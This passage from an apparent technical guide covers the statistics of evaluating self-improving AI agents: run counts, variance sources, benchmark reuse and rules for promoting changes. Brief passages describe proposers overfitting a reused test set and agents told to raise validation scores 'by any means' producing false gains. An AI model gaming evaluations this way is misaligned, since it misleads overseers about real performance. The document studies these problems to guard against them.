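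These additions extend the study beyond one model, but its evidence on order still comes from two shuffles of two related web benchmarks. *AgentStream* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) used a new task order in each of three runs. On 50 telephone-support tasks with GPT-5.4, one memory method averaged 50.0% with a spread of 36.2 points. Because the order changed with every run, the effect of order can't be separated from the model's own randomness. *Memory as a Controlled Process* (2026) reports the two separately for ALFWorld, with 1.8 points for task order and 1.1 for the model's randomness, though these figures come from only five runs.

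### How many learning runs a comparison needs

The number of learning runs depends on the size of the gain and on how much runs vary. For a comparison of two agents:

runs per agent = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × s² / Δ² ≈ 15.7 × s² / Δ²

Here s is the standard deviation of a score between runs, and Δ is the true difference. The 1.96 sets the two-sided significance level at 5%. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, so four out of five such experiments would detect the difference.

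To detect a gain of 1.5 points when s is 2 points, an evaluator needs 15.7 × 4 / 2.25, or about 28 learning runs per agent. If s is 1 point, about 7 are enough.

| True difference | s = 1 point | s = 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 points | 7 runs | 28 runs |
| 3 points | 2 runs | 7 runs |
| 4.5 points | 1 run | 4 runs |

These figures are minimums because, with so few runs, the evaluator also has to estimate s from the data, which adds about one run per agent to each figure. A single run gives no estimate of s.

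The p-values in the Salesforce study imply that s was about 1.2 points across all of WebArena. At that spread, detecting a 1.5-point gain takes about ten runs per agent. With three runs, a real gain of that size would reach significance only about one time in five, but the 4.5-point loss was much easier to detect. The failure to confirm the gain is therefore weak evidence against ReasoningBank, while the loss in those two shuffled orders is harder to dismiss.

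Anyone using published standard deviations to plan an experiment should also check how they were calculated. Those in the Salesforce tables appear to divide the sum of squared deviations by the number of runs, rather than by the number of runs minus one. With three runs, this makes the standard deviation about 18% too small, and an experiment planned from it would have a third too few runs.

Most published comparisons fall well short of these numbers. Zeng and colleagues collected 171 results from nine papers on self-improving agents and found that the new method led its strongest competitor by a median of 3.4 points. Only six of those results were averages over several learning runs. The table shows how many runs per method are needed to detect a 3.4-point lead.

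| Benchmark | One test per learning run | Many tests per learning run |
|---|---|---|
| SpreadsheetBench | 5 | 1 |
| OfficeQA | 10 | 5 |
| ALFWorld | 19 | 9 |
| Terminal-Bench | 23 | 3 |

Repeating the tests helps most on Terminal-Bench, where most of the noise comes from the tests and little from the learning. On ALFWorld, repeating the tests cannot replace new learning runs, no matter how many times it is done.

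Large effects can be detected with far fewer runs. In the puzzle experiment by Zhang and colleagues described earlier, stored solutions raised accuracy by 38 points. The standard deviations over ten runs were only 3.6 points without memory and 3.1 with it, so almost any pair of runs, one with memory and one without, would have shown the difference.

Cost is one reason why researchers do so few runs. *Is One Score Enough?* (2026) points out that each new order requires repeating the entire sequence with all its memory updates. But the cost is not always prohibitive. One pass through WebArena with GPT-5-mini cost Ye and colleagues about $25, so 28 runs for each of two agents would cost roughly $1,400, plus a little for the memory.

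### Crossing runs, orders and tasks

A shop can separate the sources of variation by repeating each one while it holds the others fixed.

| What the shop repeats | What stays fixed | What the spread shows |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of one frozen memory | The memory and the test requests | Luck in single attempts (σ) |
| Learning runs from an empty memory | The order of requests | Chance in what the agent stores (τ) |
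| Orders | The set of learning requests | Dependence on the sequence (ω) |
| Test requests | The finished memories | Dependence on this sample of requests |

For example, the shop could take 300 old refund requests and put them in four random orders. The agent learns from each order three times, starting with an empty memory each time, which produces twelve memories. The shop freezes these memories and tests each one four times on 100 other requests. *The Past Is Prologue* (2026) used the same kind of frozen test after shuffled learning sequences. Every memory is tested on the same separate requests after learning ends, so the position of a hard request in the learning sequence can't distort the score.

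To estimate τ², the shop calculates the variance between the average scores of runs in the same order and subtracts σ²/4, the noise left after averaging four tests. It estimates ω² similarly, from the averages of the four orders. With so few repeats, an estimate can be negative, and Zeng and colleagues then set it to zero.

With J orders, R runs per order and M tests per memory, the variance of the overall average is:

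ω²/J + τ²/(J × R) + σ²/(J × R × M)

Suppose ω is 1.8 points, τ is 1.5 and σ is 3. Different ways of using twelve learning runs then give these standard errors:

| Orders | Runs per order | Tests per memory | Standard error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 1 | 2.0 points |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 1.3 |
| 12 | 1 | 1 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | 1.1 |
| 12 | 1 | 4 | 0.8 |

Doing all twelve runs in one task order makes the average look more precise than it is, because the spread between those runs doesn't include variation between orders. Using a new order for every run, as AgentStream does, gives the most accurate average but doesn't separate τ from ω. Using four orders with three runs each gives a somewhat less accurate average but shows whether τ or ω contributes more to the variation.

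The formula leaves out the choice of test requests, which can be the largest source of uncertainty. When *RRSI* (2026) repeated its search for better harnesses, the two results differed by at most 1.8 points, less than the uncertainty from the sample of tasks. The shop can estimate this uncertainty by repeatedly drawing 100 requests at random from its test set, with repeats allowed, and recalculating the gain each time. It should keep all attempts at a request together, because they tend to succeed or fail together.

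Testing both agents on the same requests and pairing their results reduces the noise in the comparison. Suppose two agents each solve about 55% of 200 requests. With a separate sample for each agent, the standard error of the difference is 5.0 percentage points. If they attempt the same requests and get different results on 12% of them, the standard error falls to 2.4 points. Separate samples would need about four times as many requests to match that precision.

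Using the same task orders for both agents can also reduce the number of learning runs needed, but only when both learn. If order causes half of the variance and affects two memory methods equally, pairing runs by order cuts the 28 runs per method in the earlier example to 14. On VisualWebArena, shuffling the tasks hurt Agent Workflow Memory but not ReasoningBank, so pairing would save fewer runs there. Order shouldn't affect a control without memory, so pairing against one saves little. That control needs only repeated tests, which take less compute than learning runs.

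The shop should look at the spread of gains as well as the average, because its customers will deal with an agent from a single learning run. With an average gain of 1.5 points and the values of ω and τ above, about one learning run in four would leave the refund agent performing worse than it did with no memory.

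## Deciding which changes to keep when a benchmark is reused

The shop can test each change that a learning run makes to the refund agent, such as a new set of lessons or a rewritten order-lookup tool, on an evaluation set of 200 old requests and keep the change only if it helps. But if the shop reuses the same 200 requests for many rounds, it will probably make some false promotions, which are changes it keeps even though they don't help with new requests. This can happen even when the grader is always right and the agent doesn't help write the tests.

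### Three sources of false promotion

Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, trace false promotions to three sources:

- Picking the best of several candidates. Suppose eight changes have no effect, but chance gives each one's measured gain a standard deviation of 2.4 points. If these errors are independent, the best of the eight will appear to add 3.4 points on average.
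- Testing many times. A test that wrongly passes 5% of useless changes has a 64% chance of passing at least one in 20.
- Proposing changes shaped by earlier scores. The proposer, usually a language model, learns from each score what suits these 200 requests and builds the next change accordingly.

Statisticians correct for the first two by counting tests. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. Testing eight candidates in each of 20 rounds makes 160 tests, so with a permitted error rate of 0.05, each candidate would have to pass at 0.05/160, or about 0.0003. This correction works only if nobody used the test requests to design the candidates.

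Repeatedly using scores from the same benchmark to choose changes can raise the score without improving the agent. As an extreme example, suppose half of the 200 test requests deserve a refund and the agent decides at random. A proposer submits 100 versions of the agent, each with its own random decisions, and sees only their total scores. It reverses the decisions of every version that scored below half, then builds a final version that takes the majority decision on each request. The final version gets about 71% of the test requests right, but only 50% of new ones.

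The final version would also pass a corrected test. It differs from the original agent on about 100 requests and wins about 71 of them. A version that was no better would do this with a probability of about 0.00002, well below the Bonferroni threshold of 0.0005 for 101 tests. The correction fails because the final version was built using earlier results on the same requests. A language model that rewrites a prompt in response to scores does something similar, though far less efficiently.

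### Limiting what the test set reveals

Using fresh requests in every round would solve the problem, but the shop would need a steady supply of graded ones. In *The reusable holdout* (2015), Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed a way to keep using the same hidden dataset. Researchers can query it many times, basing each query on earlier answers, as long as the answers reveal little about individual examples. Adding noise to the answers is one way to ensure this. Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt's Ladder (2015) applies the idea to competition leaderboards by releasing a new, rounded score only when a submission clearly beats the best so far.

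Both methods limit how much the search can learn from the hidden data. If the feedback so far could have taken only N different forms, the search could have arrived at no more than N different versions, and a statistician can allow for all of them. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, give the resulting bound for n test tasks, which holds with probability 1 − δ:

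gap between measured and true success rate ≤ √(ln(2N/δ) / (2n))

Six yes-or-no answers have 64 possible histories. Six exact scores on 200 requests have about 66 trillion, because each score has 201 possible values. With δ at 0.05, the bound for 200 requests is 10 points with no feedback, 14 points after six yes-or-no answers and 30 points after six exact scores. These bounds are worst cases, but they show why a small test set becomes unreliable faster when it returns detailed scores.

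### How REUSE decides

Sun and colleagues apply this counting to promotions in a system called REUSE (Risk-controlled Evaluation Under Sequential Evolution). Each round works as follows:

1. The proposer creates up to K candidates. It can study a separate set of development tasks as much as it likes, and it knows the earlier promotion decisions.
2. REUSE runs the candidates and the current agent on the same hidden evaluation set.
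3. For each candidate, it counts the tasks that only the candidate solved (wins) and those that only the current agent solved (losses). It ignores tasks on which both had the same result.
4. It applies a paired sign test to the wins and losses.
5. If several candidates pass, it promotes the one with the largest measured gain. If none passes, it keeps the current agent.
6. The proposer learns only which candidate REUSE promoted, if any.

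The sign test relies on the fact that a candidate no better than the current agent has at most an even chance of winning any task on which the two differ. The p-value is therefore the chance of getting at least that many heads from a fair coin:

p-value = P(at least W heads in W + L tosses)

W is the number of wins and L the number of losses. REUSE compares the p-value with a threshold that depends on the round and on how many promotions have already happened. Let α be the permitted chance of any false promotion in the whole run, t the round, and m the number of earlier promotions. The error budget for one comparison is:

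budget = α × 1/(t(t + 1)) × 1/((m + 1)(m + 2)) / (C(t − 1, m) × K^(m + 1))

The two fractions after α divide α among the rounds and the possible numbers of promotions. There are C(t − 1, m) × K^m decision histories that could have led to round t with m promotions, since the promotions could have happened in any m of the t − 1 earlier rounds and each could have gone to any of the K candidates. One more factor of K covers the candidates in the current round.

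REUSE uses part of this budget for the sign test and the rest to calculate a lower bound on how much each promoted candidate improves the agent. It adds these bounds up into a running certificate of the total gain, which the proposer never sees.

The budgets for all comparisons that could arise add up to at most α. So with probability at least 1 − α, every promotion in the run is a real improvement and the true total gain is at least as large as the certificate.

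### The refund agent's first rounds under REUSE

Suppose the shop sets α to 0.05, tests eight candidates per round and gives half the budget to the sign test. In round 1, the budget for each candidate is 0.05 × 1/2 × 1/2 / 8, or about 0.0016, so the sign test's threshold is about 0.0008.

One candidate and the current agent have different outcomes on 45 of the 200 requests. The candidate succeeds on 30 of those and the current agent succeeds on the other 15. The candidate's measured success rate is therefore 7.5 points higher, but REUSE rejects it because its p-value is about 0.018. A candidate that succeeds on 34 of the 45 and fails on 11 has a measured gain of 11.5 points and a p-value of about 0.0004, so it passes.

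The threshold then becomes stricter, especially after a promotion:

| Situation | Threshold for the sign test | Wins needed out of 45 |
|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 0.0008 | 34 |
| Round 2, nothing promoted | 0.0003 | 35 |
| Round 2, one promotion | 0.00001 | 37 |
| Round 100, three promotions | 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ | Even 45 would not be enough |

Small evaluation sets therefore soon become useless under REUSE. Sun and colleagues also give a formula for the smallest true gain that REUSE can reliably detect:

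smallest detectable gain = √(2 × d × ln(2/budget) / n)

If the two versions differ on 10% of tasks, an evaluation set of 2,000 tasks can reveal a gain as small as about 2.7 points in round 1 and 6.0 points in round 100 after three promotions. With 10,000 tasks, the figures are 1.2 and 2.7 points. Sun and colleagues prove that, for a class of threshold rules, the threshold has to rise at a similar rate when the proposer can adapt to earlier decisions.

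### What the guarantee requires

The evaluation tasks must be a random sample of the tasks the agent will face. Requests from December, for example, might not be typical of those in July. The tasks must also be independent of the proposer, the development data and the starting agent. A public benchmark isn't independent if the proposer's model saw it in training, and neither are old refund requests that the agent has already learned from.

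The proposer should receive information from the evaluation set only through decisions about which changes to keep. The Darwin Gödel Machine breaks this rule because its agents read logs of their own benchmark attempts before proposing a change. An operator who adjusts the proposer's instructions after looking at the scores also breaks it. If the agent has a memory, the operator should also freeze it during the test.

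Even when all this holds, the guarantee covers only the average success rate, which can hide losses on some kinds of request.

### The test on land-cover data

Sun and colleagues tested REUSE on Covertype, a dataset for predicting what kind of vegetation covers a piece of land. In each round, a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, proposed up to eight changes to a program that trains a classifier on a table of measurements. Each run lasted 200 rounds. The researchers did 30 runs with an evaluation set of 2,000 examples and 30 with one of 10,000, and they used 50,000 other examples to estimate each promotion's true effect.

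The comparison uses simplified versions of other promotion rules. "Best-of-K" promotes the candidate with the largest positive gain. The Bonferroni version divides 0.05 equally among all 1,600 comparisons in a run. Final gains are in percentage points, and false promotions are totals over 30 runs.

| Rule | Gain with 2,000 examples | Promotions per run | False promotions | Gain with 10,000 examples | False promotions |
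|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-K | 7.04 | 13.0 | 75 | 7.19 | 71 |
| SICA-style | 6.36 | 12.3 | 72 | 6.56 | 62 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine-style | 3.89 | 6.4 | 34 | 4.03 | 18 |
| PACE-style (5% test per candidate) | 6.45 | 6.4 | 4 | 7.23 | 3 |
| Bonferroni-style | 2.35 | 1.3 | 0 | 6.90 | 0 |
| REUSE | 7.02 | 3.2 | 0 | 7.19 | 0 |

(The first two columns of promotions are for 2,000 examples.)

REUSE made no false promotions, while best-of-K made 75 with the smaller set, about one in five of its promotions. REUSE's average gain still only matched best-of-K's, so the false promotions can't have done much harm overall. The standard errors imply that final results varied less between runs with best-of-K (a standard deviation of about 0.4 points) than with REUSE (about 1.4), so a team doing only one run would face more risk of a poor result with REUSE.

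The argument for REUSE's extra correction for the proposer's adaptation rests mainly on theory, because the experiment doesn't show that the correction was necessary. The Bonferroni rule, which ignores adaptation, also made no false promotions. With 2,000 examples, best-of-K's final gain was only 0.43 points larger on the reused set than on the held-out examples.

REUSE's error budget also doesn't easily explain its large lead over the Bonferroni rule with 2,000 examples. With eight candidates per round, REUSE has the more lenient threshold only in the first six rounds, and only until its first promotion. After that its threshold is always stricter, yet it promoted more than twice as many changes. Sun and colleagues note that REUSE can use development data to choose one candidate before testing, which allows a more lenient threshold. A difference like this might explain part of the lead.

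The experiment is also very different from handling refund requests. Classifying table rows provides thousands of cheap, independent test examples, whereas agent benchmarks often have a few hundred expensive tasks. Sun and colleagues leave tests on coding agents to future work.

### PACE: a test for each candidate

*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) uses a more lenient test that can stop early. It works like a series of bets on the candidate, starting with a stake of 1. Each win multiplies the stake by 1.5, and each loss halves it. The software promotes the candidate if the stake reaches 20. If the candidate is no better than the current agent, the stake can't grow on average, so the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1/20, or 5%.

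Eight wins in a row are enough for PACE to accept a candidate, since they multiply the stake by 1.5^8, or about 25.6. The candidate with 34 wins and 11 losses would finish with a stake of about 470. The candidate with 30 wins and 15 losses would finish with a stake of 5.9, so PACE would reject it unless enough of its wins came early.

The 5% limit applies to each candidate separately. If all 1,600 candidates in a 200-round run were useless, up to 80 could pass on average. ZayxShawn makes no claim about the whole run and treats the effect of reusing the tasks as something to measure.

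The experiments used small Qwen2.5 models that answered school mathematics problems, with 40 problems for choosing prompts and 120 others for checking the choices. In one test, the starting prompt contained a harmful instruction, so removing it was a known improvement. A greedy rule, which kept any change that raised the score, kept three or more changes per run, and 30% to 42% of them were not real improvements. PACE kept only the real improvement. With the 3-billion-parameter model, accuracy rose by an average of 74 points under PACE and 54 under the greedy rule, but the greedy runs varied so much that five runs are too few to establish a difference in the average.

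PACE can also miss part of a small gain. When a milder handicap in the starting prompt lowered the score by about 18 points, the greedy rule recovered all of the loss and PACE recovered 14 points.

### Statistical Gödel Machines: new evidence for each decision

*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) describes a system, SGM, that avoids adaptation to the test data by fixing each candidate before drawing new examples to compare it with the current version. The k-th test gets an error budget of 0.05/(k(k + 1)), which is 0.025 for the first, 0.0083 for the second and 0.00045 for the tenth. The budgets add up to at most 0.05, so the chance of ever accepting a change that isn't an improvement is also at most 0.05.

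The shrinking budget makes small improvements hard to accept. In one simulated setting with at most 512 observations per test, a modest improvement had a 29% chance of passing at the usual 5% level but only a 4.6% chance in the tenth test.

The new examples can be random draws from a fixed pool, even if some have appeared before, but the guarantee then applies only to performance on that pool. If the shop drew repeatedly from its 200 old requests, SGM could confirm an improvement on those requests but not on new ones.

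In one experiment, Wu and colleagues used SGM to choose settings for a numerical integration program. Without confirmation tests, 76.5% of runs accepted at least one change that was no improvement. None of SGM's 2,000 runs did, and its final success rate was 77.7%, compared with 75.8% without the tests. SGM needed about nine times as many paired evaluations. But testing every candidate at the 5% level also avoided these errors, used fewer evaluations than SGM, and reached a success rate within 0.02 points of SGM's. At a stricter accuracy requirement, SGM brought no benefit.

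### When false promotions matter

A false promotion can make the agent worse or have no effect. In Wu and colleagues' simulations with artificial effects, SGM had fewer runs with a false promotion than the 5% tests, but at least 98.7% of the reduction came from changes with no effect. SGM also ended with lower performance because it rejected more of the useful changes. In the integration experiment, by contrast, every run with a false promotion had accepted at least one harmful change.

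The Covertype program had plenty of room to improve, so best-of-K could make mistakes and still do well. PACE's experiments also include a case where no large gain was available and the model answered with some randomness. The greedy rule made 13 to 21 changes per run, and 72% to 100% of them were false according to the check on other problems. The smallest model lost 4.9 points of accuracy, while the larger ones lost less or nothing. PACE made fewer than one change per run.

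Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, compare several rules for deciding which changes to keep when agents can edit their prompts, memory and workflow. They tested two models on two sets of reading questions and one set of programming problems, with 30 rounds and five runs per setting. Their own rule, TRUST, limits the expected share of harmful changes among those it accepts, which is less strict than trying to avoid accepting any.

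| Rule | Average final gain | Accepted changes that were no improvement | Average largest fall from an earlier peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 23.6 points | 45.6% | 5.0 points |
| PACE | 22.4 | 1.1% | 0.01 |
| TRUST | 24.8 | 2.8% | 0.05 |

The greedy rule had a larger average gain than PACE and the largest gain of any rule in two of the six settings. It did worst on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents. With one model, it gained 7.9 points there, while TRUST gained 11.6. The two versions of SGM in the comparison accepted only three changes in total.

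TRUST's formal guarantee is much weaker than its results. With Gao and colleagues' settings, it allows up to 30% of accepted changes to lower the success rate by ten points or more. The guarantee also assumes that the bias from reusing the tasks stays below a chosen limit, and the paper gives no way to find the right limit from data.

False promotions therefore matter most when real improvements are rare, or when a bad version can do damage before a later round replaces it. A five-point drop in the success rate does the shop little harm during a private search, but if that version handled 1,000 customer requests a week, it would cause about 50 more failures a week. Staff also spend time reviewing changes that have no effect.

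The shop can use different rules for searching and for deployment. It could let the search continue from unproven versions, then test one finished version against the current agent on 200 requests that the search never used. A single test at the 5% level needs no correction for multiple comparisons, so 30 wins and 15 losses would be enough to justify deploying the new version.

### Why reuse often does less harm

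Real proposers seem to overfit a reused benchmark much less than the worst case that theory has to allow for. Bertran and colleagues cite earlier studies in which gains on heavily reused machine-learning benchmarks largely carried over to fresh data. They attribute this to successful strategies usually being simple enough to describe in a few words, which leaves little room for details about individual test examples.

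In a test of this, agents built on Claude Opus searched for good machine-learning models on eight datasets. Another agent compressed each winning strategy into a prompt of 32 or 64 tokens. A fresh agent then received only that prompt and the training data. With 32 tokens, it largely reproduced the original performance. For a language-modelling task, 16 tokens were enough, but performance dropped sharply at eight.

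The researchers also ran searches in which the agent learned only whether each new model beat the best so far. These did at least as well as searches with full scores, which suggests that an agent with good development data may lose little under REUSE's restricted feedback. Bertran and colleagues count the possible feedback histories as REUSE does, but they bound the error in each measured score rather than test whether each promoted version beats the previous one.

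Agents overfit when the researchers gave them access to the validation data and told them to maximise the score by any means. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the held-out result. Short prompts could not reproduce these false gains.

This evidence is reassuring for large test sets and simple strategies. The validation sets had at least 5,000 examples, while SICA used 50 tasks. An agent's memory can hold hundreds of specific notes that would not fit into 32 tokens. The shop could ask a fresh agent to rebuild the improvement from a short summary of the lessons. If the agent failed, that wouldn't prove overfitting, because useful facts about the shop can also be too long for a short summary.

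Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) prove in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* that an agent that modifies itself keeps a general guarantee of being able to learn from limited data only if there is a fixed limit on the complexity of everything it could become. In their example, a classifier draws its boundary with a polynomial and may raise the polynomial's degree whenever this improves its score. Each increase can look like progress, but without a cap on the degree, the classifier can eventually fit any pattern, including noise.

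They propose two gates: a change must improve the validation score by a set margin, and the result must stay below a complexity cap that depends on the amount of data. For the refund agent, a cap could limit how many rules it learns from 200 requests. The theorem is about guarantees that hold for every possible distribution of tasks, so an agent without a cap may still learn well in practice.

### Reporting the winner's score

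The winning version's score in a search is usually too high, even if that version is the best one, a problem statisticians call the winner's curse. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proposes a correction called SIREN, which runs after the search on tasks the search did not use. It repeatedly splits these tasks in half, uses one half to weight the shortlisted versions by their scores, and measures the weighted result on the other half.

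In tests with prompts for eleven models on mathematics and law questions, the winning prompt's score exceeded the reference value by an average of 1.0 to 3.1 points, depending on the subject and search method. SIREN's average error was at most 0.2 points.

Much of that difference comes from the choice of reference. SIREN's weights are nearly equal: a prompt with 40% accuracy gets only 1.1 times the weight of one with 30%. The reference uses the same weights, so it is close to the average of the shortlist. The best prompt should therefore score above it even without luck.

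Another method in the study gives a better estimate. It picks a winner using half of the tasks, scores it on the other half, and repeats this over ten splits. The ordinary winner's score was 0.7 to 0.9 points higher than the score from this method. Even that gap may slightly overstate the winner's curse, since the best prompt is harder to find with half as many tasks. The shop could use the same method to report its final result, but this would correct only the reported number, not any false promotions made during the search.

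### A new harness or more tries

Even with a correct promotion rule, searching for a better harness may not have been the best use of the computation. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared the search with giving an agent more tries. The comparison used the 89 command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, three models and a budget of five attempts per task. The table shows average success, with and without access to the benchmark's own tests.

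| Use of the budget | Without the tests | With the tests |
|---|---|---|
| One try with the original harness | 68.2% | 67.6% |
| Five separate tries, keeping the best | 72.3% | 82.0% |
| Five tries, each revising the last | 69.3% | 76.9% |
| A harness improved over five rounds | 67.4% | 69.7% |
| A harness adapted to each task separately | 71.8% | 75.5% |

The comparison with tests is somewhat unfair to the improved harness, which gets one final try, while the agent with five tries can use the tests to pick a correct solution. The shop also pays for a harness search only once, whereas five tries cost more on every request. But even on the tasks that guided the search, the improved harness beat one try with the original by only 2.1 points, or about two tasks out of 89. The researchers also found that the improvements carried over poorly to tasks outside the search.

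Results were better on long games, which are harder for current agents and give more detailed feedback. With equal budgets, adapting the harness to each game beat repeated revision with a fixed harness by 80% on ARC-AGI-3 and by 11% on the games in EdgeBench. Because each harness was fitted to a single game, these gains are evidence that an agent can adapt to a given game, but provide little evidence about how it would do on a new one.

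## Following an agent over many rounds

If the shop improves its refund agent every week, it gets a series of scores, one per round. A series can show whether the agent is still getting better, which a single before-and-after comparison can't. But very different processes can produce the same first few scores.

### Why two rounds settle nothing

Suppose the refund agent solves 50% of requests before the first round and 60% after it. A simple model treats each gain as a fixed multiple m of the gain before it:

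next gain = m × last gain

If m is 0, the agent made one early gain and nothing follows. If m is between 0 and 1, the gains continue but shrink, and their total approaches a limit:

total gain = first gain / (1 − m)

If m is above 1, each gain makes the next one larger.

| Success rate | m = 0 | m = 0.6 | m = 0.8 | m = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| After round 1 | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
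| After round 2 | 60% | 66% | 68% | 72% |
| After round 3 | 60% | 69.6% | 74.4% | 86.4% |
| After round 5 | 60% | 73.1% | 83.6% | Impossible |
| Limit | 60% | 75% | 100% | None |

With m at 0.6, the agent's score levels off at 75%, perhaps because a quarter of the requests need information that the agent can't get with its tools. With m at 0.8, each round removes a fifth of the remaining failures, so the agent could eventually solve almost every request. The first two scores are the same in every column, so you can't tell from them which process is at work.

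A third score is less useful than it looks in the table, because a test on 200 requests has a standard error of about 3.3 points and the columns for 0.6 and 0.8 differ by only 2 points after round 2. Telling the two columns apart at that point would take about 4,400 requests, even if the first two scores were exact. After round 5 they differ by over 10 points, and 200 requests are enough.

The last column breaks off because a success rate can't exceed 100%. Measuring accelerating improvement therefore requires harder tasks or a scale without a ceiling, such as the length of task an agent can complete. Cunningham and colleagues (September 2026) take up the same question for AI research as a whole, asking whether a loop in which AI speeds up AI research can sustain itself.

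The choice of which score to plot can also create an upward trend. Many papers plot the best score so far, which can never fall. If 80 agents all had a true success rate of 20% and each attempted 60 tasks, the best score would still reach about 33% by luck.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine over 80 rounds

That calculation roughly matches the early tests of the Darwin Gödel Machine, the system whose agents rewrite their own code. Its best agent reached 50% on SWE-bench, far more than luck would explain. The strongest agents also had to confirm their scores on 200 tasks.

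It is harder to show that earlier gains helped produce later ones. To test this, Zhang and colleagues ran a version in which the starting agent made every change, so later agents could get better at fixing bugs but the agent making the changes never improved. *From 0-to-1 to 1-to-N* (2026) collects the published results for this version and others. The Polyglot figures come from 50 tasks.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
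|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20% | 14% |
| Full system | 50% | 38% |
| The starting agent makes every change | 39% | 28% |
| Greedy search | 39.7% | 30% |
| No archive, only the latest working agent | 23% | 14% |

With a fixed editor, the score still rose by 19 of the 30 points, although the gains came early and then tapered off. The other 11 points are moderate evidence that better agents also made better changes. On 200 tasks, 11 points is only about twice the standard error of the difference, before counting variation between runs, and the gap on Polyglot is five tasks. One run on SWE-bench took about two weeks, which makes runs hard to repeat.

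Even a solid lead over the fixed editor would mean only that the gains shrank more slowly than they would have otherwise, not that they were growing.

The changes did carry over to other models. The search used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but with Claude 3.7 Sonnet the final agent solved 59.5% of 200 tasks, compared with 19.0% for the starting agent. With o3-mini, the final agent solved 33.0% and the starting agent 23.0%. Transfer between benchmarks was uneven. The agent developed on SWE-bench doubled the starting agent's score on Polyglot, while the one developed on Polyglot raised the SWE-bench score only from 20.0% to 24.5%.

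### Which agent makes the best next version

The Darwin Gödel Machine favours parents with high scores, on the assumption that a better programmer is also better at improving itself. But Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, found a mismatch between an agent's benchmark score and its potential for further improvement, so their system rates an agent by the scores of its descendants.

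Suppose refund agent A solves 65% of requests and its two offspring solve 63% and 64%. Agent B solves 60%, but its offspring solve 67% and 71%. A curve of best scores would have favoured A until B's offspring appeared. Rating each agent by its offspring's scores favours B. This rating also measures more directly whether gains lead to further gains, though it is only as good as the benchmark behind it, and two offspring are a very small sample.

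An agent may perform well without repeated rounds. *Live-SWE-agent* (2025) describes an agent that writes its own tools while it works on a task. On 60 SWE-bench Verified problems, it solved five more (8.3 percentage points) than the best of three earlier self-improving agents, each of which had needed more than 500 hours of preparation.

*Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026) uses a cleaner test of what the rounds achieved, because it scores the final agents on tasks that played no part in the search. Its comparison systems get feedback from 60 tasks in SWE-bench Pro, and all the final agents are then tested on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 50 from Polyglot. This helps protect against overfitting, but a score on 50 tasks has a standard error of up to 7 percentage points, so small differences between agents may be due to chance.

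### Dream-RSI: improving the search itself

Some systems try to improve the way they search for improvements. In *Dream-RSI*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), most of them at Google, describe a system in which an agent searches for better programs, and a separate piece of code, the exploration policy, steers the search. The policy decides which earlier attempts to build on, how many to run at once and when to stop. Each round has three steps:

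1. The agent searches under the current policy, and the software saves every attempt and its score as a branching tree.
2. A model rewrites the policy several times. The software replays each version on the saved trees, revealing the stored result whenever the policy chooses a branch. This costs very little, because nobody has to run the attempts again.
3. The version with the best replay score steers the next real search.

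The current policy is always among the candidates, so the chosen policy can't do worse than the current one on the saved trees. It can still do worse in the next search, because a replay doesn't include the results of branches that were never tried.

The main control used the same agent, grader, starting policy and budget limit per round, but never changed the policy. Comparing against it separates the benefit of a better search from that of a longer one. One task was to write a fast program for the lasso, a common statistical method. After five rounds, the researchers timed the programs on six datasets that the search had not used.

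| Model | Policy | Agent calls | Average running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Fixed | 550 | 3,587 ms |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Updated | 317 | 2,931 ms |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | Fixed | 3,200 | 2,517 ms |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | Updated | 1,879 | 2,351 ms |

The first average is misleading. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the updated policy's program was faster on one very large dataset and slower on the other five, as Zheng and colleagues acknowledge. By the geometric mean of the time ratios, which counts each dataset equally, the program was about 13% slower than the control's. With Gemini 3.7 Flash, it was faster on five of the six datasets and about 8% faster overall. The reduction in agent calls is more consistent, at just over 40% with both models.

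Business Standard repeated a figure of up to 162 times fewer calls for Dream-RSI. That figure compares it with SimpleTES, an older system that used a different model and 51,200 calls. Compared with the fixed policy, Dream-RSI used about 1.7 times fewer calls.

On four tasks that involved writing code for graphics processors, the updated policy either matched the control with 1.8 to 2.4 times fewer attempts or produced code that ran 1.4 to 2.1 times as fast on a similar budget. After ten rounds on three mathematical problems, it was slightly ahead on one, level on another and slightly behind on the third. The feedback between rounds seems to reduce the number of attempts the search needs, and sometimes to improve its results, but these results don't show that the gains grow from round to round.

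On one of the graphics tasks, the policy cut the number of attempts per round from 110 to 50 and raised it again when progress stalled. Plotting scores by round would make the short rounds look weaker than the long ones. Plotting them against the total number of calls avoids this.

Dream-RSI also raised an agent's score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 from 72.5% to 80.9% by rewriting its harness. This experiment had no fixed-policy control because a second search would have cost an estimated $100,000 or more. The final score came from the same 89 tasks that guided the search. Of the paper's results, this one most resembles the refund agent's situation and has the weakest support.

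### The Continual Learning Exam

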